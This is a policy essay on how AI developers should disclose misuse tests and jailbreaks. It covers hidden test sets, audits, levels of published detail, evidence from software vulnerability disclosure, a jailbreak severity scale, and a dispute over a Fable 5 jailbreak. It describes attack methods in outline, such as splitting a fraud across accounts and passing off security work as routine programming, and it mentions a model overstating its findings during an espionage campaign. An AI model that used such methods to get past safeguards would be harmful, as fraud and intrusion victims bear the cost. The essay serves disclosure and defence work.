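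Supervised access lets an approved researcher from outside the company check whether the cases are realistic and the grading is fair. The researcher reads the cases on a controlled system and can't copy them, but can still remember how an attack works. Each additional reader also increases the chance of a leak and, if the cases contain details from real conversations, the risk to users.

For the invoice fraud, the developer could reasonably hold the version with account and payment records, since only its own monitoring can use them, and a custodian could hold new stories about the same fraud. The custodian should write some of those stories itself. Otherwise the developer will have seen the whole test before the custodian receives it.

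### Scores that outsiders can't check

Everyone else has to trust the owner of a hidden test, even about how many times the developer ran it. OpenAI has published data and code for its tests of how well people can monitor a model's written reasoning, but some of those tests rely on private or restricted data.

Some checks don't require revealing the test cases. Before training begins, a developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the test set, a short code that would change if anyone altered a case. An auditor could later confirm that the developer hadn't removed the cases its model failed. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the cases were any good or whether the model had trained on them. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that developers build open collections of conversations, with users' consent, and publish how closely results on these collections match results on private data. That would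 help more with common failures than with rare or specialised attacks.

Outsiders who see private evidence can reach different conclusions from those who see only the published version. In its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misbehaviour by its models was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October, relying entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out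 misalignment".

This case concerns model misbehaviour and a written risk report, but the problem is the same for a hidden misuse test. A summary can be accurate and still omit the examples that would change a reader's mind. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its pre-publication check. Still, readers have to rely on the reviewers' judgment of examples that remain private.

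METR's next assessment involved more access and more secrecy. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

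The chair of a British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the missing evidence. In a reply dated 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to give the committee the full report (White, 2026). White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

Anthropic's commercial reason is plausible, and a developer would have an even stronger reason to withhold working attacks or users' conversations. But the developer shouldn't be the only one to decide what counts as sensitive. Giving METR the right to say that important evidence is missing is a modest safeguard that would work equally well for hidden tests. An outside tester could report how many cases it read, how many the developer withheld, and whether the missing ones might change its conclusion.

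### What Illinois's audits may add

Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to have annual independent audits under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during later negotiations, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

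An auditor could check facts about a hidden test that the public can't, such as how many times the developer ran it, who could read the cases, and whether anyone trained on the original conversations. The auditor and the developer are barred from having a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This should make the auditor more credible than the developer's own staff, although the developer still hires the auditor.

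It is uncertain how far auditors will examine tests. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as a check on whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for its safety framework, the document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The NYU center similarly describes it as a check against the company's own standards. An auditor can check a developer's promise in its framework to keep hidden cases out of training, but may have no rule to apply if the framework doesn't cover how often staff may reuse a test.

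The public will see only a high-level summary, which the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the audit report. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties from weapons a model helped make, so it would not require an auditor to examine a test built from the invoice fraud.

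## How much of a working attack should be published?

A developer can show a test case to an auditor in confidence, but attackers can read any case it publishes, so the developer has to decide how much detail to include in the published version.

### Six levels of detail

Suppose the developer in the invoice case wants to report the fraud publicly. It could start by disclosing that it banned four accounts for invoice fraud. Regulators and researchers would learn a little about the scale of misuse, and attackers would learn almost nothing. But outsiders couldn't check the number, and another developer couldn't build a test from it.

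A description of the harm would add that a gang sent eleven customers false invoices in a real merchant's name, and that two paid. This information helps potential victims most, because a bookkeeper who reads it might phone a supplier before paying into a new account. Fraudsters would gain little from it, since invoice fraud existed long before chatbots.

The developer could also publish the class of technique, here dividing the work among four accounts so that no single request looks suspicious. Other developers could then write their own version and check whether their monitoring detects it, but another gang could copy the idea. The developer should probably leave out that a shared payment card exposed the group, because the next gang would use a separate card for each account. A very detailed description can be almost as useful as the attack itself. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes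 a system that turns published jailbreak papers into working attack programs.

A redacted transcript shows the conversation without the personal details or the wording that made the attack work. Readers can judge whether the model failed and whether the grader was fair, but they can't check the missing parts. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in systems built on language models, includes cleaned-up prompts with notes on what the researchers removed. They share full transcripts only with peer reviewers and the affected companies. They can supply a digital fingerprint of the full archive so an auditor can confirm that everyone received the same unaltered data.

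Technical indicators are traces that help defenders recognise a particular attacker, such as web domains, internet addresses and fingerprints of malicious files. In the invoice case, they would include the bank account that received the money and the email addresses that sent the invoices. Banks and email companies could block these and search their records for other victims. Indicators are more specific than a transcript but often safer to publish, because they point to one gang without teaching anyone to imitate it. But publishing them also tells the gang which accounts to replace, and the bank account might belong to someone the gang tricked.

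The most detailed level is a working prompt. Other developers can test it on their own models the same day, but criminals with no technical skill can use it just as quickly. The danger depends heavily on the case. Publishing the four everyday requests from the invoice fraud would help criminals very little, while publishing a jailbreak that gets a model to write malware would help them much more.

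### Arguments for openness and restraint

The main argument for publishing details is that other developers' models may have the same weakness. In *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025), an automated method of writing jailbreaks succeeded 81.0% of the time against GPT-OSS-20B, 79.5% against Llama-3, 66.5% against GPT-4 and 33.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Supporters of restraint can cite the same figures, since a published jailbreak would help people attack several companies' models. They would rather warn the other developers privately. That works for a few large companies, but many businesses run downloaded models on their own computers, and nobody has a complete list of those businesses.

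Advocates of openness also argue that attackers already have plenty of material. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which describes a public test called JailbreakBench, points out that the code for most jailbreaking attacks is public. It adds that training on jailbreaks is a promising way to make models more robust. The JailbreakBench researchers acknowledge that some will disagree with their view of the field, and sent their jailbreaks and results to leading AI companies before publishing.

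But if attackers have plenty of public jailbreaks, so do developers, and publishing another helps both less. The argument also applies better to methods from academic papers than to a method that investigators found in one gang's account, because other criminals may never have seen that method.

*ADVERSA* (2026) studies how safeguards hold up over long conversations. It names the kinds of framing that worked, such as presenting a request as academic work, because earlier papers had already described them. It withholds the exact prompts on the grounds that they could help attackers while adding little for researchers, who can ask for them privately.

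Openness also lets outsiders check what a company says about an attack. A company might exaggerate an attack to make its model look powerful, or announce a fix that blocks only the original wording. Showing the evidence to a few reviewers in confidence can answer some of these doubts, but the company usually chooses the reviewers.

Secrecy can also hide neglect. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a report emailed to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again on 20 May received no meaningful feedback. The authors then wrote to individual Anthropic researchers, one of whom answered and promised to pass a detailed report to the right teams. Without the published account, Anthropic's customers would not have known about the delay.

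Public pressure works only if the developer can do something about the problem, but the same paper calls such jailbreaks "inherently complex to fix". The American security policy think tank CNAS (2026) also expects jailbreaks to persist because no model generalises perfectly, though it thinks developers can strengthen their defences enough to keep attacks to a minimum.

When a developer is slow to fix a problem, researchers have good reason to withhold the prompt, but not to keep the whole problem secret. They can put pressure on the developer and warn its customers by publishing the harm, the class of technique, the affected model and the date they reported it. Publishing the prompt too would add some pressure, but it would probably help attackers more than customers.

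### What happened after software flaws became public

Software security has the same debate and much better data. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it is publicly disclosed, in records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software. They matched known flaws to the malicious files that exploited them, then checked when each file first appeared on a customer's computer.

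Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000-fold. That was the largest increase, not the typical one, and they were counting different malicious files, not victims. Some of those files may have been repackaged copies of the same attack, although they doubt that copies explain the whole increase. Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the study, so the increase also started from a low base.

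Secrecy had not protected those early victims. The average zero-day attack lasted 312 days before disclosure, and 11 of the 18 flaws were not previously known to have been used in one. Before disclosure, a few attackers could hit their chosen targets almost unopposed for a long time, whereas afterward many attackers went after anyone who hadn't updated. A government ministry might reasonably prefer the situation after disclosure, and a home user the one before it.

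Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured how attackers respond to disclosure using 14 honeypots, computers that exist only to attract attacks. They recorded attacks during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched them to a random selection of 328 flaws. Publishing a flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day, compared with flaws that stayed secret. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by about 0.48 per computer per day.

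Patches can help attackers too, because they reveal where the flaw was. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication with a patch and 40 days without one. These estimates are rough. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and when Arora and colleagues used a different statistical method, the estimated effect of publishing fell from 0.74 attacks a day to about 0.11.

Disclosure also makes software companies release patches faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Telang and others, found that once a flaw was public, a company that had not yet released a patch became nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. A mathematical analysis by Arora, Telang and Xu, summarised by Arora and colleagues, concluded that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is best for society.

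*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. The fully disclosed flaws had a higher risk of a first attack, and attacks on them spread faster and reached more targets.

Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* studied exploit code, the software equivalent of a working prompt. When someone released exploit code before a patch was available, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier. Flaws with public exploit code also had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as other flaws. Part of that gap may be because people write exploit code for the flaws most worth attacking, but the evidence still suggests that publishing a working attack is considerably more dangerous than publishing a description.

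### Why AI may be different

In software, disclosure often helps defenders more than attackers, but Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn that this "cannot be assumed for AI research". The balance depends partly on whether a good defence is possible and whether attackers would have found the method anyway.

A software company can usually fix a flaw by changing the faulty code, but training a model against one jailbreak may leave some of its variants working, as in the rapid-response experiment described earlier. Attackers could therefore use a published jailbreak as a starting point long after the developer has blocked the original.

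AI developers that run their own models have a large advantage because they can update a classifier once and protect every customer. When a software company releases a patch, its customers still have to install it, and Arora and colleagues blame slow installation for some of the later attacks. Publishing an attack after a fix may therefore be safer for a model such as Claude than for a program on millions of office computers. Developers of downloadable models don't have this advantage because they can't update other people's copies.

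Jailbreaks also take less skill to recreate than software exploits. Someone who reads about a software flaw may need weeks of expert work to write exploit code, but a jailbreak can be ordinary text, and a reader with a good description might be able to write one in an afternoon. Withholding the exact prompt therefore probably delays attackers less than withholding exploit code does.

Developers could test some of this with their own records. Arora and colleagues needed honeypots to count attacks, but a company that runs its own model can see most attempts to jailbreak it, except where it has agreed not to keep the conversations. It could count attempts that resemble a particular jailbreak in the month before and the month after somebody publishes it, and report the change without printing the prompt.

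### The dispute over indicators

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude against roughly 30 organisations. It contains no indicators of compromise, but it divides the attack into six phases and explains the type of technique used. The operators split the work into innocent-looking tasks and pretended to be professional security testers.

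Security researchers objected, including Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," and added that the techniques were standard and that existing tools could detect them.

According to the technology news site The Stack, a security specialist who writes as djnn said such reports normally contain details including domains, file fingerprints, phishing addresses and techniques matched to the ATT&CK catalogue. Anthropic hadn't even named the open-source hacking tools involved. The Stack contrasted this with an October 2025 report from the security company Volexity, which did publish indicators for a suspected Chinese group that used language models.

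Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but that "it's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". A chemical manufacturer without an agreement therefore couldn't use them to search its own network for signs of the group. A common reason for keeping indicators private is to avoid alerting the attackers. Anthropic had already banned this group's accounts and announced the investigation, although the group might not have known which of its servers Anthropic had identified.

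Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for prompts, code samples and failures. Indicators would have helped defenders find this particular group, but Easterly wanted them to learn how such attacks work and how much difference AI makes.

Anthropic had disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, but it gave no failure rate. Publishing one would have answered part of Easterly's question at little risk, but releasing the prompts would have been harder to justify because they had got Claude to take part in the attack.

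Ten months later, Anthropic published much more. Its September 2026 report "includes snippets of the malicious code and AI prompts", according to an Associated Press story on WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). Several of the hacking cases list the attackers' internet addresses or domains. Anthropic printed a sample of the French advertising agency's fake news sites and offered the full list separately.

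The level of detail varies by subject. In its biology cases, Anthropic withholds the biological agents and techniques, with the exception of the chikungunya virus. It also withholds the names of countries and institutions, partly because identifying the scientists could put them in danger, and it does not claim that they meant harm. For the chikungunya project, it outlines the aims, which shows why the work was worrying, but leaves out which changes to the virus the researchers had in mind.

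Anthropic discloses more about distillation. It shows what it calls a small sample of the techniques that rivals used to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, and it describes one method while still introducing defences against it. Anthropic is an obvious victim of these attacks, so much of the risk of publishing fell on Anthropic itself. Taking the same risk with a technique that threatened other people's computers would be harder to defend.

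Some indicators are also becoming less useful. The espionage group whose AI agents kept rebuilding its malware could make a published file fingerprint out of date within days. A description of the group's methods should last longer, so the kind of detail Easterly requested is more valuable now than when attackers had to rewrite their tools by hand.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when it brought Claude Fable 5 back into service. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, according to Quartz (2026). The levels run from CJS-0, for findings of no real concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

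| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | One software flaw | Many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Much effort and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
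| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level, for example if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon or if it is worse when combined with another, but they can't lower it. This should make it harder for a company to downplay an embarrassing result, though it could still score each axis too low.

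Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been substantial. If a jailbreak gets a model to find the same flaw today, the gain is zero because every scanner already detects it, so the finding is now CJS-0.

The scale therefore implies that the best time to publish a jailbreak depends on what other tools can do. Publishing a secret jailbreak immediately raises its discoverability score to the maximum, but its capability gain score falls only as other tools catch up. A working prompt is most dangerous to publish while the model can do something that attackers can't do any other way. Once attackers can do the same thing with other tools, publishing the prompt is much less dangerous, and other developers can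 still use it as a regression test.

A developer could reassess its old jailbreaks every few months and release those whose capability gain has fallen to zero. The rule against lowering a score doesn't seem to prevent this, since a later assessment gets a lower level in the Log4Shell example. However, the draft sets no timetable for reassessment. The developer would also have to test each jailbreak on its newest model, because a prompt that once helped a model find only Log4Shell might help a stronger one find flaws that no scanner detects, which would raise the jailbreak's capability gain again.

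The discoverability axis works better for jailbreaks that researchers report than for those that developers find in real misuse. A researcher may be the only person who knows a method, so it can reasonably score zero while the researcher keeps it private. If the developer found the jailbreak in a criminal's account, at least one attacker already has it and may have sold it to others. Scoring it as secret because the public hasn't heard of it would repeat the mistake that the zero-day study exposed.

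The invoice fraud would not get a score, because Anthropic treats fraud without hacking as outside the scope of its cyber safeguards. But its capability gain is close to zero, since anyone can write a polite letter about a change of bank. The developer could therefore safely publish almost everything about the case except the personal details and the payment card that exposed the gang.

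## When should an attack be disclosed, and to whom first?

The developer can publish most details of the invoice fraud as soon as the bank has warned the merchant's customers. A jailbreak that still works needs more care, because publishing it could help attackers as well as other developers. Software companies have faced this problem for decades and usually use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes it later, either by agreement or when a deadline passes.

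### How it works in software

A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. The vendor confirms the flaw and releases a fix, and then one of them publishes a description. The international standard for this process, ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018), covers how vendors should receive reports and tell users about fixes. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 29147:2020* (2020) lists its stages as preparation, receipt, verification, repair, release and follow-up.

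The people who find or pass on flaws set the best-known disclosure deadlines. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that relays reports between researchers and vendors, publishes flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if attackers are already using the flaw, and later publication if the fix means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC argues that without a responsible route to publication, researchers often feel they must publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

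Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, used to give vendors 90 days to release a fix and then wait another 30 days so users could install it. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced in November that Project Zero would now publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not they were fixed. The deadline drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which set out the old rules, gives the example of a flaw that was patched on day 83 and stayed secret until day 113. Under the new policy, that flaw would become public on day 90.

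AI is the main reason for the change. Attackers can use language models to work out almost immediately what a patch fixed, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. Attackers are also more likely to find the same flaw independently. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it has little time to argue with vendors about whether each one is fixed. Vendors warned that an immediate cut could expose users to unfixed flaws, so the deadline falls in steps.

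An example with invented numbers shows why long deadlines have become risky. If somebody else has a 1% chance of finding the flaw on any given day, the flaw has a 74% chance of staying private for 30 days (0.99^30), but only a 40% chance for 90 days (0.99^90).

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) applies similar reasoning to flaws that Anthropic finds in other organisations' software. From January 2027, vendors will have 30 days to deal with serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, instead of 90 for both. Unlike Project Zero's policy, this sets deadlines by severity. Silvanovich argues against doing so because attackers are just as likely to find a minor flaw as a major one. Anthropic will also still wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details, the kind of delay Project Zero has just abandoned. Project Zero has the better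 argument if most attackers can work out a flaw from its patch, although the wait may still slow down less capable ones.

Both organisations allow much less time, generally seven days, once attackers are using a flaw. Keeping it quiet then mostly protects the attackers.

Project Zero also announces that a flaw exists without giving the details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). Other companies that build on the product then know to expect a fix, and attackers learn very little.

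### Why jailbreaks fit this schedule badly

It is often unclear when a jailbreak has been fixed. Retraining may leave some variants working, and Anthropic expects that a jailbreak exploiting a basic ability of the model would take a long time to patch. A disclosure deadline that starts with the report, like Project Zero's, can still work as long as the finder withholds the exact prompt.

By the standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities, jailbreaks that investigators find in real misuse would fall under the seven-day timetable, while the longer deadlines suit jailbreaks that a researcher has found and told nobody else about.

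The same attack may also work on several companies' models. The nearest equivalent in software is a flaw in a shared component. BSI, the British standards body, publishes guidance on how the companies that write the fix can coordinate with those that depend on it. If five companies' models share a weakness, the first company to announce a fix gives attackers a reason to try the other four, so the companies need to agree on a date. This is hard even for five companies, and it is impossible to coordinate a date with everyone who runs a downloaded model.

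Jailbreaks have no common register. In software, a flaw normally gets a number on the public CVE list, so everyone can tell they are discussing the same one. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, also runs a service for coordinating reports. Since 17 September it has used its own platform, VINCE-NT, which supports cases involving several parties better than the Carnegie Mellon platform it replaced (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). Without anything similar for jailbreaks, two developers can block the same method under different names and never share their findings. A register that recorded the class of technique, the affected models and the dates would solve much of this problem without publishing any prompts.

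### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing more of this system for AI. Researchers would use a standard report form, so that a developer could reproduce a flaw without a long exchange of emails. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. That promise matters because finding a jailbreak usually means breaking the developer's terms of use. Shared infrastructure would send each report to every company the flaw might affect.

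A body that collected working jailbreaks for many models would be an obvious target for theft. It could reduce the risk by storing only descriptions and contact details, and having the finder send the prompt directly to each affected developer. This would be slower, and some finders wouldn't bother to send it.

Many developers pay for reports through bug bounties. Anthropic (2025) offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, which reliably gets past safeguards across many topics. In this case, the topics concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The program tested safeguards before their release, which is the best time to find a weakness. Anthropic later began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats found on public forums.

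Developers decide which findings their bounties pay for. A researcher who found a narrow jailbreak, or a way to split an invoice fraud among four accounts, would have earned nothing from that programme. Some bounties also require strict confidentiality. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biological jailbreaks of ChatGPT agent put all prompts, responses, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. That is sensible for a method that might help somebody make a weapon, but an agreement with no end date replaces coordinated disclosure with permanent secrecy. It can also stop the researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. A better agreement would let the researcher tell affected developers at once and publish a description after a fixed period, while keeping the dangerous details private.

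Large developers have their own channel, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. In 2025 its members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and worrying new capabilities. The agreement lets a company warn its rivals without negotiating confidentiality each time. But it is voluntary, concentrates on severe risks to public safety and national security, and leaves out the many smaller companies that run downloaded models. It also didn't prevent the most public dispute so far over a jailbreak report, which involved two Forum members.

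### Fable 5: from release to export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US and UK governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had notified the government several times about the launch and that the government had not objected.

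Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found that they could get Fable 5 to do some security work it was supposed to refuse by presenting the request as routine programming. Anthropic sent their report for review to Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security. Moussouris said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the researchers had tried the method on known flaws and on code in which they had planted flaws. Their report discussed no new flaws in real software.

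Anthropic's own description changed slightly. On 12 June it wrote that the technique had identified a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June, its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Accounts conflict on how the government learned of the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a nearly accidental disclosure. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Axios' sources describe a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon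 led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a third version, from Politico, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

In *Fortune*, Kahn (2026) wrote that it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable or when it first contacted Anthropic. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. If Amazon told Anthropic first and left time for a reply, it roughly followed the usual practice for disclosing software flaws. If it was testing for the government, Anthropic may never have had a chance to respond before officials became involved.

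The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spoken with Anthropic for hours early that day and failed to persuade it to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote publicly that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

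Anthropic says it argued that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things. Officials could easily have taken that argument for a refusal. Whichever account is right, both models were still running when a letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m.

The letter imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use either model, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

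Semafor reported another possible motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan notes that the evidence was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. If the suspicion was right, the government had a much better reason to hurry, just as software vendors get seven days instead of 90 to fix a flaw that attackers are already using.

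### Was the jailbreak serious?

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Many outside researchers agreed that the government had overreacted. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter, and AI Village, a community of AI security researchers, helped to draft it. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good". AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) accepted that governments have a right to regulate AI companies, but called for a more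 transparent process.

The administration focused on the underlying model. An official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was serious.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique could do, because flaws that Haiku can exploit can't show whether the technique would also have made the model do work that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but doesn't describe testing it on flaws that other models can't find. That test would have addressed the government's worry much more directly.

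The choice of reviewer didn't help either. Moussouris had advised the government on cybersecurity and had relevant expertise, but Anthropic had made the choice on its own. According to Kahn, a source told Axios that the administration saw Moussouris as a partisan opponent and that the choice might have inflamed the dispute. A reviewer whom both sides had accepted before any jailbreak appeared would have been harder to dismiss.

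### The new classifier and the return of access

Anthropic trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. Moussouris had predicted that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's figure seems to contradict the first prediction, although it covers only the reported technique, not variants of it.

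The second half has better support. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but it doesn't publish how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that after the model returned, users complained of tighter restrictions on coding and of blocked questions about basic biology. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

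On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off. CyberScoop described the outcome as an agreement with the Commerce Department on new guardrails and classifiers. According to Anthropic, researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is unclear how far the new classifier, rather than two weeks of negotiation, changed the government's mind.

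Anthropic also promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. It set up a HackerOne programme for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Its severity scale should eventually help define "significant", but the promise includes no deadline.

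Software disclosure norms wouldn't have barred Amazon from telling the government. Before publication, CERT/CC shares flaws with trusted parties who can help, including its sponsors and critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk. But a software vendor would normally have had weeks to respond. Anthropic had at most three days between the launch and the order and, by its own account, 90 minutes from the first warning.

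### What the law requires

None of the main reporting laws would clearly have required Anthropic to report Amazon's finding. They cover incidents that cause serious harm, along with a few kinds of dangerous model behaviour, and the researchers harmed nobody.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties for the most powerful general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
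| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Does misuse count? | Only if it causes catastrophic harm | Largely the same test | Yes, if it leads to serious harm |

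California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in particular ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A developer must report misuse that results in this kind of harm, but doesn't have to report a working jailbreak on its own. The developer must also report some model misbehaviour, including a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

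The threshold excludes nearly all the misuse in the companies' published reports. The invoice fraud falls far below it. People directed the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, and nothing Anthropic published suggests damage on the scale the threshold requires.

New York's deadline is much shorter, but its amended law defines an incident in largely the same way, so developers will have to report a disaster sooner but won't have to report many more kinds of misuse. The reporting period can start before the developer is certain that an incident has occurred, once it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has.

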